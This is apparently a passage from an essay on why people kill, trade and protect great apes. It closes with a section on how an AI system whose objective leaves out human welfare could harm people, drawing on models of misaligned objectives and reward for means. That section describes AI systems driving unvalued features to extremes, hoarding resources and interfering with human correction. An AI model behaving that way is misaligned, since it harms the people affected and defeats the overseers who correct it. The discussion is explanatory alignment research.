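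Davis and colleagues found that killing for food was also more common in villages that earned little or nothing from growing vegetables. They suggest that people there may have hunted orangutans because they lacked other food or income. This resembles the earlier test of whether a hunter would stop if he could get equally cheap pork. The finding is only a correlation, and these villages differ from others in many ways, but hatred would not explain the pattern.

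Most of this killing fits indifference, then, but hardly any of it was a side effect. In 305 of the 328 cases, the killer wanted to use the ape's body, take its infant or get rid of it. Cantor describes people rearranging the habitats of animals they don't hate. He is right about the lack of hatred, but his description leaves out the people who saw an ape and killed it because they decided its life mattered less than a meal or a crop.

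The survey also does not prove that a person who killed an orangutan gave its life no weight. A family short of meat might eat an orangutan that it would have spared in a better year, and a man who killed one out of fear might regret it afterwards. The interviewers did not ask what these people would have given up to avoid killing.

About a decade after the first survey, Massingham and colleagues asked about killing orangutans less directly. They interviewed 431 people in 79 of the villages where someone had earlier reported seeing an orangutan. They described a man called Kevin, who works in the forest and has a wife and two children, and asked what he would do in various situations. When Kevin had a weapon and saw an orangutan of a kind that had damaged his crops before, 3.5 per cent said he would kill it. When he and his family had not eaten meat for a while, most said he would leave the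 orangutan alone.

These answers fit poorly with the importance of food in the earlier survey. Tastes may have changed, other meat may have become easier to buy, or people may have learned what to tell interviewers. Massingham and colleagues also recorded many "other" answers without finding out what they meant.

In 24 of the 79 villages, or 30 per cent, somebody reported that a person there had killed an orangutan in the last ten years. In nine villages, or 11 per cent, somebody reported a killing in the previous year, about half the proportion in the earlier survey. The drop might be real, but the interviewers spoke to only five or six people per village instead of about ten, so they were more likely to miss a killing. The researchers found no clear sign that people were killing fewer orangutans, or that conservation projects had made a difference.

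People who knew that orangutans were declining were more likely to say that Kevin would do something illegal. This is the opposite of what one would expect if villagers killed orangutans only because they did not know how rare the animals had become. It does not show that villagers knew and didn't care, because people who live where hunters are active may both notice the decline and expect others to hunt.

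### Why a few deaths a year matter

Orangutans breed so slowly that their populations can replace very few extra losses. *Conservation Strategies for Orangutans* puts the maximum growth rate of a population free from threats at 2 per cent a year, which few wild populations are likely to reach. A population shrinks if people kill a larger percentage of it each year than it could otherwise have grown.

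If *g* is the yearly growth rate without killing, *k* the fraction that people kill each year and *N*₀ the starting number, the number left after *t* years is

*N* = *N*₀ × (1 + *g* − *k*)^*t*.

Take 1,000 orangutans in fairly poor forest, where the population would grow by 1 per cent a year if nobody killed any.

| Killed each year | Orangutans left after 50 years |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 |
| 2% | 605 |
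| 3% | 364 |
| 4% | 218 |

This simple calculation assumes that people kill fewer orangutans as the animals become rarer. If people kept killing the same number each year, the decline would speed up. The calculation also leaves out chance events, such as a fire or a run of male births, which can wipe out a small population.

More detailed models point to a similar limit. Massingham and colleagues cite work suggesting that a population will eventually die out if people kill more than about 1 per cent of adults a year in poorer habitat, or 2 per cent in the best habitat. In iDiv's *Dramatic decline of Bornean orangutans* (2018), Serge Wich puts the danger point at 1 per cent of adults and compares it with an estimate that Borneo was losing 3 or 4 per cent.

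How far the killing exceeded the limit depends on how many orangutans there were. At the time of the survey, researchers thought Kalimantan had about 42,500. If so, 630 to 1,357 killings a year would be 1.5 to 3.2 per cent of the population. Meijaard and colleagues published a range of 0.9 to 3.6 per cent for females, but they had divided the number of females killed by the number of orangutans of both sexes. If half the population was female, their figures give a range of 1.8 to 7.3 per cent.

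Later surveys found many more orangutans, so the same number of killings would threaten the population less. If Kalimantan had two-thirds of the roughly 100,000 orangutans that IUCN's assessors counted on Borneo in 2016, 630 to 1,357 killings a year would be 0.9 to 2.0 per cent of its population. Even these percentages may be too high, because there must have been more orangutans in 2008 than in 2016. The higher estimate of 1,950 to 3,100 killings a year would still be 2.9 to 4.6 per cent. Killing was probably around or above what the population could bear, but the estimate of three or four in 100 depends on using either the older population figure or the higher killing rates.

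Even the higher killing rates cannot directly account for most of Borneo's orangutan losses. At 1,950 to 3,100 a year, people would have killed between 31,000 and 50,000 orangutans over 16 years, about a fifth to a third of the 148,500 that Voigt and colleagues estimated were lost in that period. Killing contributed more than these figures show, because a dead female has no more young and the survey covered only part of the island. Hunger and lost habitat may explain much of the rest. The interviews therefore show that killing was a major cause of the decline, but not necessarily the main one.

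### The trade in live orangutans

Only six of the 328 orangutans were killed for their young, but the live trade has left more evidence than the meat trade because an ape kept as a pet may be found alive. Taking an infant from the wild nearly always means killing its mother, so Sherman and colleagues count each infant found in captivity as one killing and one illegal capture.

Researchers collected 2,229 reported crimes against orangutans in Indonesia between 2007 and 2019, including killing, injury, capture, possession and sale. They used government reports, newspaper articles and the records of rescue centres and other organisations. Nearly all the trade was local. International trade accounted for 0.4 per cent of the crimes against Bornean orangutans and 4.3 per cent of those against the two Sumatran species. Smugglers may be better than pet owners at avoiding detection, but on these figures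 the CITES ban on international trade applies to very few of the crimes.

Researchers can only guess how many crimes went unreported. Each known killing stands for ten if the authorities detect 10 per cent of killings, and for about 83 if they detect 1.2 per cent, an old estimate for poaching in the United States. Assuming detection rates below 10 per cent, Sherman and colleagues estimate that killing removed 5.1 per cent of Bornean orangutans and 14.3 per cent of Sumatran and Tapanuli orangutans combined, which they compare with the yearly limit of 1 to 2 per cent. If 14.3 per cent were a yearly rate, killing would have removed more than four-fifths of Sumatra's orangutans in 13 years, but according to the long-term estimates a fall of that size took about 75 years. The records are good evidence that the trade continued, but they can't reliably show how large it was.

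People who keep orangutans need not dislike them, and some are no doubt fond of theirs. Sherman and colleagues note that in parts of South-East Asia a wild pet is a sign of wealth and importance. When Massingham and colleagues asked what Kevin would do with an infant whose mother he had killed, about 40 per cent of respondents said he would keep or sell it. An owner who feeds and plays with a young orangutan cares about that animal but may never have asked how it came to be for sale, and buying it rewards the person who shot its mother.

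Indonesia has banned the killing and capture of orangutans since 1932 but rarely punishes anyone for it. The 2,229 reported crimes led to 22 court cases and 20 convictions. Between 1993 and 2016, according to National Geographic, the authorities confiscated 440 orangutans from the pet trade and prosecuted seven cases. The maximum fine is about $7,000, and the longest prison sentence in that period was two and a half years.

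Mongabay's commentary *Indonesia's orangutan trafficking cases reveal need for a change in approach* (2026) argues that when the authorities do act, too many cases end with the courier and leave the organisers and financiers alone. It adds that capturing an orangutan is easier to justify when farmers alone bear the burden of living beside wildlife. A farmer whose orchard has been raided can then protect the crop and make money by shooting the mother and selling her infant.

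The weak enforcement is evidence of the government's attitude as well as its resources. Confiscating a pet costs little and offends only its owner, while a serious investigation takes money and may upset influential people. Indonesia's national parks with orangutans had between 0.28 and 2.11 enforcement officers per 100 square kilometres, below the 3 to 11 that Sherman and colleagues give as best practice. The ban suggests some concern for orangutans, but a government that cared much about them would have brought more than the 22 cases it took to court in 13 years.

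### Hunting since Wallace's time

People were killing orangutans long before anyone cleared Borneo's forests for palm oil. The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace collected 29 in Sarawak in 1855, and another collector, Selenka, took about 400 between 1892 and 1895. Visitors to Borneo today may walk for days without seeing one.

Meijaard, Welsh and colleagues (2010), in *Declining Orangutan Encounter Rates from Wallace to the Present*, used such accounts to estimate how much rarer orangutans had become. They gathered records of 77 expeditions from hunters' books, museum catalogues and modern fieldworkers, including only forest lightly disturbed by people. After allowing for the length of each trip, they estimated that expeditions met an orangutan about every second day in 1850 and about every 13 days in 2005, roughly a sixfold fall.

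Modern surveyors often look for nests instead of animals, so they may walk past orangutans that Wallace's trackers would have spotted. In recent surveys where teams moved quietly and searched for the apes themselves, the rate was about one every five or six days, which reduces the fall to about threefold. Nineteenth-century hunters also went where orangutans were plentiful and seldom wrote about trips on which they found none, so the researchers compared only trips on which people met at least one. They could not be sure that the orangutan population had fallen as steeply as the rate of meetings, since orangutans may have learned to hide from people or may once have gathered in larger groups.

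They thought hunting was the best explanation. Nobody has recorded an epidemic in wild orangutans, and large-scale forest clearance did not begin until the 1960s and 1970s. But they had too few records from 1900 to 1960 to tell whether most of the decline came before or after clearance began, which weakens the evidence from timing. Other evidence also points to hunting. A genetic study in Sabah suggests that the state's orangutan population fell at least tenfold within the last century or two. Orangutans are still common in the east of the state, where people have no tradition of hunting primates, and absent from most of the west, where people used to hunt them heavily.

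Some of the killing goes back much further. Thousands of orangutan teeth lie in old deposits at Niah in Borneo and Padang in Sumatra, places where the species had vanished before naturalists arrived. The teeth are so numerous that people may have hunted orangutans as often as wild pigs.

Meijaard and colleagues suggest that orangutan hunting may have increased in the nineteenth century because colonial governments suppressed head-hunting. Head-hunting had made large areas of Borneo too dangerous to travel through, so the orangutans there were fairly safe. After the suppression, hunters could go further from their villages. Some writers have also suggested that orangutan heads replaced human ones as trophies. If these explanations are right, a policy meant to save human lives had the side effect of making orangutans easier to kill, and hunters killed them because they had a use for them.

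Collectors also killed apes to use them. Wallace, who sent an orangutan skeleton to a museum, depended on the animals' existence and hunted them out of interest rather than hatred. Villagers who hunted apes for meat or medicine were less interested in the animals themselves, but their hunting also reduced ape numbers. Different kinds of use can add up to a large decline even when nobody intends one.

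### Gorilla meat in a war

In eastern Congo, war and mining brought armed and hungry people into the forests of Grauer's gorilla. The Rwandan genocide of 1994 drove hundreds of thousands of refugees across the border, and a civil war followed in 1996. According to *Catastrophic Decline of World's Largest Primate* (Plumptre, Nixon and colleagues, 2016), the war led to an estimated five million deaths. Militias and soldiers took control of small mines deep in the forest, far from farms and markets, and the people there lived partly on wild animals. *Primates in peril* describes the same threat to bonobos from guns, soldiers and displaced people.

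Plumptre, Nixon and colleagues estimated that 3,800 Grauer's gorillas survived (range 1,280 to 9,050), down from about 16,900 before the war. In Kahuzi-Biega National Park, the gorillas' former stronghold, numbers had fallen by 87 per cent. The teams collected their data in areas where more than 150 rangers had died in 20 years, and could visit only 40 of the 120 places they had chosen at random. They filled the gaps with records from patrols and other surveys.

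Plumptre, Kirkby and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Grauer's gorilla (Gorilla beringei graueri) and other primate populations*, report a larger survey, with 230 transects in the park and the neighbouring Oku Community Reserve. They estimated that this area alone held 5,252 gorillas, more than the earlier total for the whole subspecies, and raised that total to 6,800. The earlier team had seen little of the Oku forest and had applied too low a density to the places where gorillas lived. The revised total still represents a fall of about 60 per cent since the 1990s.

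The best evidence for hunting is that chimpanzee numbers in the same forests did not change significantly between the 1990s and the later survey. Loss of forest should have harmed chimpanzees at least as much as gorillas, since chimpanzees depend more on tall fruit trees. Surveyors sometimes confuse the two species' nests, so part of the contrast could be a counting error, but this is unlikely to explain such a large fall in gorillas. In the lowlands, gorilla nests were also more common farther from mines and roads, up to about 7 kilometres from a mine and 10 from a road.

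Hunters had practical reasons to prefer gorillas. A cartridge costs money, and one used on a gorilla yields far more meat than one used on a monkey or a small antelope. Gorilla groups are also easy to track, and the males stand their ground while chimpanzees slip away. Plumptre, Kirkby and colleagues think these differences helped the chimpanzees survive.

This pattern could have arisen without the miners hating gorillas, or even caring less about them than about chimpanzees. A man in a remote camp during a war may have had little else to eat, and some of the hunters might gladly have bought beef instead. Miners who ate the meat knew what it was, but for the companies that eventually bought the tin, gold or coltan (an ore used in electronics), the gorillas' deaths were a distant side effect of mining.

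## Evidence against indifference: extermination and protection

A person who gave apes' welfare no weight would not spend extra money or effort to hurt or protect them. People appear to have done both. Some have offered money for dead orangutans or shot gorillas and left the meat, while others have spent fortunes and whole careers trying to keep apes alive.

### Bounties on an oil palm plantation

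In 2008, managers of an oil palm plantation in East Kalimantan heard at a meeting that animals were damaging the young palms. The general manager ordered staff to control pests including rats, monkeys, porcupines and orangutans, according to a company lawyer quoted by ANTARA News in 2011. Two pest-control workers later admitted to police that they had killed primates there. They were paid Rp 1 million (about $110) for each orangutan and Rp 200,000 for each monkey. They chased the animals with dogs, then shot, stabbed or hacked them, and photographed the bodies to claim the money.

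The plantation's owner, Khaleda Agroprima Malindo, denied ordering any killing. Its lawyer said the policy was to drive orangutans away or relocate them, and that the directors had stopped it in 2010. In April 2012 a court convicted a manager and another employee of ordering the killings and the two workers of carrying them out. *Indonesia: Men Jailed for 8 Months for Killing 20 Orangutans* (Mattangkilang, 2012) reported that each man was also fined between $2,200 and $3,300. These were the first such convictions of people connected with Indonesia's palm oil industry, according to Eco-Business' *It's either orangutans or cheap palm oil*. The law allowed five years in prison, and the forestry minister urged an appeal, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia minister calls for heavier sentences for 4 who killed orangutans* (2012).

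The figure of 20 orangutans is probably a misreading. HeraldNet's *2 Indonesians killed orangutans as pests* (2011) gives "at least 20" as the total for orangutans and proboscis monkeys together, and a police spokesman told ANTARA that the suspects had admitted to killing two orangutans and 20 monkeys. But the real number of orangutans killed may be much higher than two. At the workers' rates, those 22 animals would have cost Rp 6 million. The company's lawyer had heard that police seized 20 receipts for pest control, each for Rp 20 million to Rp 25 million, or at least Rp 400 million in total. Some of that money may have paid for killing rats or other work, but the total is far more than the 22 animals would have cost.

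For the managers, the killing was removal, because they wanted to stop animals from eating the palms. For the workers it was use, because they needed orangutans to kill in order to earn bounties. Most of the orangutans survived the air-rifle pellets, and the workers tied them up and left them to bleed or starve. Some of this cruelty may have been hostile, but indifference is enough to explain it, because a worker who doesn't care about an animal's pain has no reason to bother ending it. The managers' list of pests also suggests that they had no special grudge against orangutans.

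This may not have been an isolated case. The two workers said that the owners of several plantations offered bounties, and the forestry ministry suspected two other companies of killing orangutans in Central Kalimantan. Linda Yuliani, a forestry researcher, told Eco-Business that plantation staff see orangutans as encroachers, although the plantation has replaced the animals' home.

Inus (2014) reports that two plantation construction workers in the Malaysian state of Sabah slashed a 15-year-old male orangutan with a machete and tied it up, and that it later died. They told the authorities they had wanted revenge, but witnesses said they were planning to eat it. The workers may have thought revenge would sound like a better motive. The court sentenced them to 48 months each, six times the sentence in the bounty case.

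### Monkey drives in Sierra Leone

In the mid-twentieth century, farmers in Sierra Leone joined large organised hunts, known as monkey drives, to protect their crops. William Lane-Petter, who was looking for a cheap supply of monkeys for British laboratories, wrote in his *Annual Report* (Lane-Petter, 1950) that the yearly drive killed thousands of monkeys. The naturalist Gerald Durrell later put the toll at 2,000 to 3,000 a year.

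Starin reports in *Threats to the monkeys of The Gambia* that the Sierra Leone drives continued until the mid-1960s, and compares them to smaller hunts in The Gambia. For one hunt, 11 villages supplied sticks, cutlasses and guns, and a twelfth supplied the cartridges. Together they killed about 300 monkeys. Such hunts required planning and money. Durrell wrote that the Sierra Leone drives also killed colobus monkeys, which did no damage to cocoa.

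There is no good reason to count the drives as a campaign against apes, though they would be the nearest thing to an official one if they had also been aimed at chimpanzees. Neither Lane-Petter nor Starin mentions chimpanzees among the victims. Lowes wrote in *Destruction in Sierra Leone* in 1970 that green monkeys and mangabeys were the only primates officially considered vermin, but the drives had ended a few years earlier, so the list may have changed. Hunters with guns and nets could also have killed chimpanzees they came across.

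Lowes described chimpanzees as "ruthlessly hunted", but said people in Sierra Leone hunted mainly for meat. In some Muslim areas of the country, people traditionally left all primates alone.

### Sabotage and revenge

In mid-2007, gunmen killed seven mountain gorillas in less than two months in Virunga National Park, in eastern Congo (Jenkins 2008, *Who Murdered the Virunga Gorillas?*). That was nearly 2 per cent of the roughly 380 gorillas then living in the Virunga volcanoes. In the worst attack, in July, the killers shot a silverback and several females of one family. They left the bodies behind, so they were not hunting for meat.

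Suspicion fell on charcoal traders, who were illegally cutting the park's trees to make charcoal for the city of Goma while rangers tried to stop them. In 2008 the Congolese authorities arrested a former head of the park on suspicion of arranging the killings to protect the trade. The arrest does not prove that he arranged them, and other armed groups were also active in the park.

If the suspicion was right, whether the killings count as removal or use depends on how the killers expected to benefit. The killings were removal if the killers thought a forest without gorillas would have fewer rangers. If they wanted to frighten and demoralise the rangers, the killings were use, because that plan needed gorillas the rangers cared about. Either way, the killings were an attack on the people protecting the gorillas. A charcoal trader with no feelings about gorillas would have had a motive to shoot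 them only because other people valued them.

Revenge after attacks on people is more likely to involve hatred. Mitani and colleagues note that chimpanzees have occasionally killed small children, and that such attacks turn whole communities against apes. Earth Island Journal's *Lion Shaped Mountain* reports that chimpanzees in part of Sierra Leone eat crops and sometimes attack people and livestock, and that villagers hunt and kill them. Neither account gives a number of revenge killings. Revenge is also hard to distinguish from self-protection, because a parent who kills a chimpanzee after an attack may want to punish it, to stop it attacking another child, or both. Going after chimpanzees that posed no danger would be one sign of hostility. In the area Earth Island Journal describes, chimpanzees are born every year and many live into old age, which suggests that the villagers are not trying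 to wipe them out.

Other people in Sierra Leone put up with considerable losses. The primatologist Tatyana Humle told Mongabay, in *Chimps in Sierra Leone adapt to human-impacted habitats, but threats remain* (2019), that villagers in one study area did not kill chimpanzees out of fear or for eating their crops.

### Chimpanzees for laboratories

For much of the twentieth century, Sierra Leone was a major supplier of live chimpanzees. *Geza Teleki and the Emergence of Sierra Leone's Wildlife Conservation Movement* (Munro, 2015) traces the modern trade to the 1920s, when the New York animal dealer Henry Trefflich opened an outpost in Freetown. NASA was one of his biggest customers and reportedly used many of the chimpanzees in flight tests. By the 1970s two dealers in Sierra Leone controlled the trade, and most of the animals went to medical laboratories in the United States.

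The Sierra Leone chapter of *West African Chimpanzees* (Kormos, 2003) gives estimates of 2,574 chimpanzees exported between 1957 and 1968 and 1,582 between 1973 and 1978, a total of 4,156. The number that hunters killed to obtain them is much less certain. Geza Teleki, a primatologist who campaigned against the trade, estimated that hunters killed five adults for every infant they caught. At that rate, hunters would have killed about 20,800 adults if all the exported animals were infants.

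That estimate is hard to reconcile with Teleki's survey. If hunters killed five adults for each infant, the exports of 1973–1978 alone would have required killing about 7,900 adults, yet Teleki thought only 2,000 chimpanzees remained in the country soon afterwards. Teleki may have undercounted, since a later census cited by Garriga and colleagues put the population at 5,580. Some of the exported animals may also have come from neighbouring countries or been older than infants. Even if hunters killed only one adult for each exported chimpanzee, the trade would have removed about 8,300 animals from the wild.

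The laboratories used chimpanzees because their bodies resemble human ones, and the laboratories would have been worse off if the species had died out. The hunters, by contrast, removed some adults rather than using them. *West African Chimpanzees* describes nets that trappers hung in trees and baited with food. The trappers killed large adults on the spot if they could not subdue them.

Medical demand could have harmed chimpanzees far more than it did. In the 1960s, surgeons tried to transplant chimpanzee kidneys into people, and *Monkeys and medical research* records the fear that this would threaten the species. Kidney disease was killing 30,000 people a year in the United States alone, and the world had perhaps 250,000 chimpanzees. One chimpanzee per patient would have used them all up in a little over eight years. Only about 10 per cent had the right blood group, so suitable donors would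 have run out within a year.

The transplants seldom kept patients alive for long, and demand for chimpanzee organs never developed. The surgeons wanted to save lives and had no reason to dislike chimpanzees. If the operation had worked, concern for patients might have harmed chimpanzees more than hatred of apes ever has.

### Whether anyone tried to control a whole population

| Case | Known scale | What those responsible wanted | Category |
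|---|---|---|---|
| Oil palm bounties | Two orangutans admitted, possibly many more | Undamaged palms | Removal |
| Monkey drives | Thousands of monkeys a year, no recorded chimpanzees | Undamaged crops | Removal |
| Virunga killings | Seven gorillas | Probably freedom to make charcoal | Removal or use |
| Revenge for attacks | No reliable total | Safety, punishment or both | Removal or hostile harm |
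| Export to laboratories | About 4,156 chimpanzees, plus those killed during capture | Animals for research | Use, with removal of adults |

The bounty scheme comes closest to deliberate control of apes. Managers gave an order to clear orangutans from the plantation and paid for results, but they had no interest in orangutans outside it. The monkey drives covered a far larger area and went on for years, but their known targets were monkeys. Exporters took large numbers of chimpanzees and would have lost their business if they had taken them all.

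A government that wanted to exterminate apes would try to find out where they lived and send hunters into forest that nobody else wanted. Governments have done this to other animals. In the United States, federal hunters pursued wolves until very few remained outside Alaska and northern Minnesota. Nothing comparable has happened to great apes, perhaps partly because apes rarely do enough damage to justify the expense. An indifferent government might well exterminate an animal that killed cattle every night and ignore one that ate some fruit.

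### The recovery of the mountain gorilla

Mountain gorillas are the clearest case of people helping a great ape. About 250 lived in the Virunga volcanoes in 1981. The 2015–2016 census found 604 there, and a 2018 census found 459 in and around Bwindi, which gives the current total of 1,063. Some of the rise came from more thorough searching, but early results of the newer census also show growth.

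*Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* (Robbins, Gray and colleagues, 2011) examines which kind of protection had worked. All the Virunga gorillas had some conventional protection, such as anti-poaching patrols and projects for people living nearby. Some groups, which were used to people, also received what the researchers call extreme conservation. A team stayed with each of these groups throughout the day, and vets treated gorillas for snare wounds, respiratory disease and other life-threatening conditions.

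Between 1967 and 2008, the closely guarded groups grew by 4.1 per cent a year while the others shrank by 0.7 per cent. At those rates, 100 closely guarded gorillas would become 223 in 20 years, while 100 of the others would become 87. The researchers estimated that veterinary care could explain up to 40 per cent of the difference, or about 1.9 percentage points. Even without that care, the guarded groups would have grown by about 2.2 per cent a year. Better protection from poachers probably accounts for most of the rest of the difference.

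The guarded groups weren't chosen at random, so the comparison isn't a perfect experiment. The researchers looked for other explanations, including chance and differences in habitat, and found they mattered little. The result fits the evidence from western equatorial Africa, where gorillas are more common in guarded forest, and it is stronger because researchers followed known animals for decades.

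Many of the people who saved mountain gorillas certainly cared about them, but that may not be the whole explanation. Mitani and colleagues point out that gorilla tourism earns Rwanda millions of dollars a year. Since 2017, the government has charged most foreign visitors $1,500 for a permit, which buys about an hour with the gorillas.

The war and genocide in Rwanda between 1990 and 1994 suggest why people protected mountain gorillas. Only one gorilla died because of the fighting. Mitani and colleagues say that both sides stayed out of the gorillas' forest, probably because the winner would collect the tourist revenue. If so, the gorillas were safe because they were profitable. Grauer's gorillas earned far less from tourists, and armed men ate them in the Congolese war that followed.

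### What protection costs, and why it is failing most apes

Few apes could receive as much care as the closely guarded Virunga gorillas. A team for every group might be affordable for a thousand animals that tourists pay to see, but western lowland gorillas still number in the hundreds of thousands, and most live in remote forest without tourists.

The billion dollars spent on orangutan conservation between 2000 and 2019 comes to about $50 million a year, or about $430 a year for each of the roughly 115,000 orangutans in the most recent estimates. The true average was lower, because there were many more orangutans at the start of the period. The plantation's bounty for killing an orangutan was a single payment of $110, about a quarter of the $430 figure.

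Land costs far more than bounties. In 2012 Eco-Business put investment in Indonesian oil palm at close to $5 billion on eight million hectares, or about $625 per hectare. If a forest holds two orangutans per square kilometre, which is a high density, a company planting oil palm there would invest about $31,000 for each orangutan it displaced, as much as conservationists would spend on that animal in 73 years. Investment is not profit, and paying a company to leave the forest alone might cost more or less than this. Still, the comparison suggests how plantations could keep expanding while conservation budgets grew. According to National Geographic, people destroyed nearly two million acres of orangutan habitat in Indonesia between 2016 and 2021.

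Mitani and colleagues, who together have more than 200 years of experience working with great apes, argued in 2024 that conservation needs to change. They think well-run national parks still work, especially where researchers stay for years. But many parks lack the money and staff to enforce the law, and most apes live outside them. Andrew Marshall, one of the group, told EcoWatch that protecting every orangutan in every protected area forever would not be enough to secure the species' future.

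Mitani and colleagues doubt that tourism could work in most protected areas, so it is unlikely to fill the gap. They want companies to keep mines and plantations away from apes, and a permanent trust fund to replace short-lived grants. They also want people who live near apes to benefit from them. At Bulindi in Uganda, for instance, a project helps farmers grow coffee, whose berries chimpanzees ignore, and gives landowners fast-growing trees so that they cut less of the forest.

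Even so, the researchers expect many and perhaps most ape populations to go on shrinking, and say conservationists already have to choose which ones to save. Earlier efforts may still have helped. The Virunga gorillas without full-time guards declined slowly, and Robbins and colleagues think they would have declined much faster without ordinary patrols. The money spent on orangutans may also have slowed their decline.

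### How much people care

The claim that people are entirely indifferent to great apes is false. Donors have given money for apes they would never see, rangers have died in forests where gorillas live, and some people in Sierra Leone gave up chimpanzees they had paid for. *Current State of the Chimpanzee Pet Trade in Sierra Leone* (Kabasawa, 2009) examines how 79 chimpanzees came to the Tacugama sanctuary near Freetown. Their owners handed in 41 voluntarily and another nine after learning that keeping them was illegal. The authorities confiscated the other 29.

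Some owners probably just wanted to get rid of an animal that was becoming difficult. But at least seven had bought a chimpanzee specifically to take it to the sanctuary, which is hard to explain without concern for its welfare.

Other acts of protection are weaker evidence of concern. Sierra Leone's president, Siaka Stevens, banned chimpanzee exports in 1978 and supported plans for the country's first national park. Teleki, who negotiated with him, told Munro that this support was "purely mercenary" because Stevens wanted foreign money and a better image before he hosted a meeting of African leaders. The chosen site had poor soil and few people, and lay outside the country's logging and mining areas. It corresponds to one of the least profitable plots in the earlier illustration. In 1983 a dealer shipped 50 chimpanzees to a Japanese drug company despite the ban, apparently because Japan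 had offered a shipment of rice in return.

The country's laws show that official concern for chimpanzees could mean little in practice. The Wildlife Conservation Act of 1972 listed chimpanzees as protected but allowed each person to kill two. By 2003 the fine for a first offence was worth about two US cents. The government introduced fines of up to $1,000 in 2007 and made the chimpanzee its national animal in 2019. It has since put a chimpanzee on the passport, prompting one critic quoted by Dialogue Earth to complain that people still killed endangered animals on sight while the government kept quiet.

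The better reading is that people's concern for apes is real but usually weak, and that those with little concern often control what happens to the apes. Concern has made the most difference where protecting apes also made money, as in Rwanda, or where the land was worth little for other uses. It has done much less to stop palm oil companies. A growing mountain gorilla population therefore doesn't show that people would protect other apes at a similar cost to themselves.

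The people who kill apes are also not necessarily those who care least about them. Marshall told EcoWatch that many people who kill orangutans or clear their forest do it to pay school fees or buy medicine for sick relatives. Bala Amarasekaran, who founded Tacugama, similarly told Mongabay in *Inside Sierra Leone's Tacugama chimpanzee sanctuary* (2022) that preaching about conservation does not work when people are hungry. A donor in a rich country can help orangutans by giving up a restaurant meal, while a poor farmer might have to give up a child's schooling. The farmer could care more about orangutans than the donor and still decide to kill one.

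## How an AI with an unrelated goal could harm people

A farmer who shoots an orangutan to pay for a child's schooling may regret it, because the farmer cared somewhat about the animal's life when making the decision. Many people who write about AI worry about a machine that wouldn't care about people's lives at all, because its designers gave it a goal that doesn't include human welfare. Such a machine would have no reason to help anyone, but explaining why it would do serious damage takes a longer argument.

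### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

Software often controls more things than its objective includes. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, observes that such a system will often push the omitted things to extreme values, which can be disastrous if people care about one of them. Suppose a program schedules lorry drivers, and its only objective is to deliver parcels quickly. Every minute of rest slows a delivery, so the schedule that best meets the objective has no rest in it, even though the program has no hostility towards the drivers.

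Russell's qualifier "often" is needed because a system won't gain from pushing every variable to an extreme. The program might also control the colour of the lorries, for example, but no colour speeds up a delivery, so it has no reason to choose an extreme one. The things in danger are those that the system can sacrifice to get more of what its objective includes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turn this idea into a mathematical model. A person cares about *L* features of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot gets an objective that mentions only *J* of them, where *J* is smaller than *L*. The person's overall satisfaction is *U*, the robot's score is *Ũ*, and both face the same limit on resources:

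- the person wants the largest *U*(*s*₁, …, *s*_L);
- the robot seeks the largest *Ũ*(*s*₁, …, *s*_J);
- only states with *C*(*s*₁, …, *s*_L) ≤ 0 are possible.

*C* rises whenever any feature rises, so increasing one feature uses up resources and reducing another frees them. Each feature also has a minimum value. In the model, the robot keeps going until its score is as high as possible, and nobody changes its objective along the way.

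If the robot settles on a final state, every feature its objective doesn't mention must be at the lowest possible value. If one of these features were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on something in its objective and get a higher score, so the state wouldn't be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Their satisfaction is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four values can add up to no more than 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, and the designers put only revenue and engagement in the objective. The table adds invented values to this example and assumes that nothing can fall below zero.

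| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | System's score | Designers' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Early | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the system does what its designers hoped, because revenue and engagement were too low and resources could be spared from diversity and well-being. Designers who checked only at this stage would conclude that they had chosen a good objective. After this stage, every improvement in the score makes the designers worse off. In the last step, the system gives up two points of diversity and well-being to gain 0.14 points of revenue and engagement. An agent that gave even modest weight to diversity and well-being would not make that trade.

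The designers still end up with 14.14 because nothing in the table can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second result concerns features that can fall much further. If their lower limit is low enough, the robot will eventually push the person's satisfaction below any given level. This requires that pushing the world too far in any direction be either impossible or undesirable, which is usually true if each extra unit of a good thing is worth less, or takes more resources to produce, than the one before. The condition fails if, for example, a person would always accept one more dollar for one less tree and the robot could get exactly one dollar per tree. The person would then lose nothing however many trees the robot felled.

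### Two ways to prevent the harm

One remedy is to make the robot leave the unmentioned features as they are. Every rise in its score is then a real gain for the person, provided the objective weights the mentioned features as the person does. But this may leave the robot little to do. At the start of the website example, diversity and well-being use 98 of the 100 units, and the other two are already split as well as they can be between revenue and engagement, so a system that could not change diversity or well-being could not improve anything. Telling a robot not to affect a long list of things is also hard when nobody has written the list down.

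The other remedy is to watch the robot and change its objective as the world changes. The website's designers could stop the system when all four values reached 5, which gives the highest possible total. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular updates can keep making the person better off, but only if the robot does not waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and does not interfere with their corrections. A wasteful robot might wreck something valuable for a tiny gain in its score, and the only guaranteed protection against such a robot is to switch it off immediately.

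The theorem applies to a powerful system that people cannot correct, or cannot correct in time. It does not imply that every product with an incomplete objective will end in disaster, because developers revise the objectives of AI systems, often many times.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines a different mistake, which is to reward a step towards the goal as well as the goal itself. For example, a system might earn 100 points for finishing a job but then have to wait 10,000 steps before starting another, so that it averages about 0.01 points per step. If its designers also give it 0.1 points for every step on which it holds the money needed for the job, it can earn ten times as much by keeping the money and never doing the job. The paper proves more generally that even a small reward for the means can lead to severe misalignment. A system with that flaw would seek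 money even when it had no use for it.

### Why most goals call for resources

A powerful AI would probably have no use for old folk songs and no reason to erase them. If an AI's goal leaves people out, the danger to them therefore depends on how much the AI needs the same things they do.

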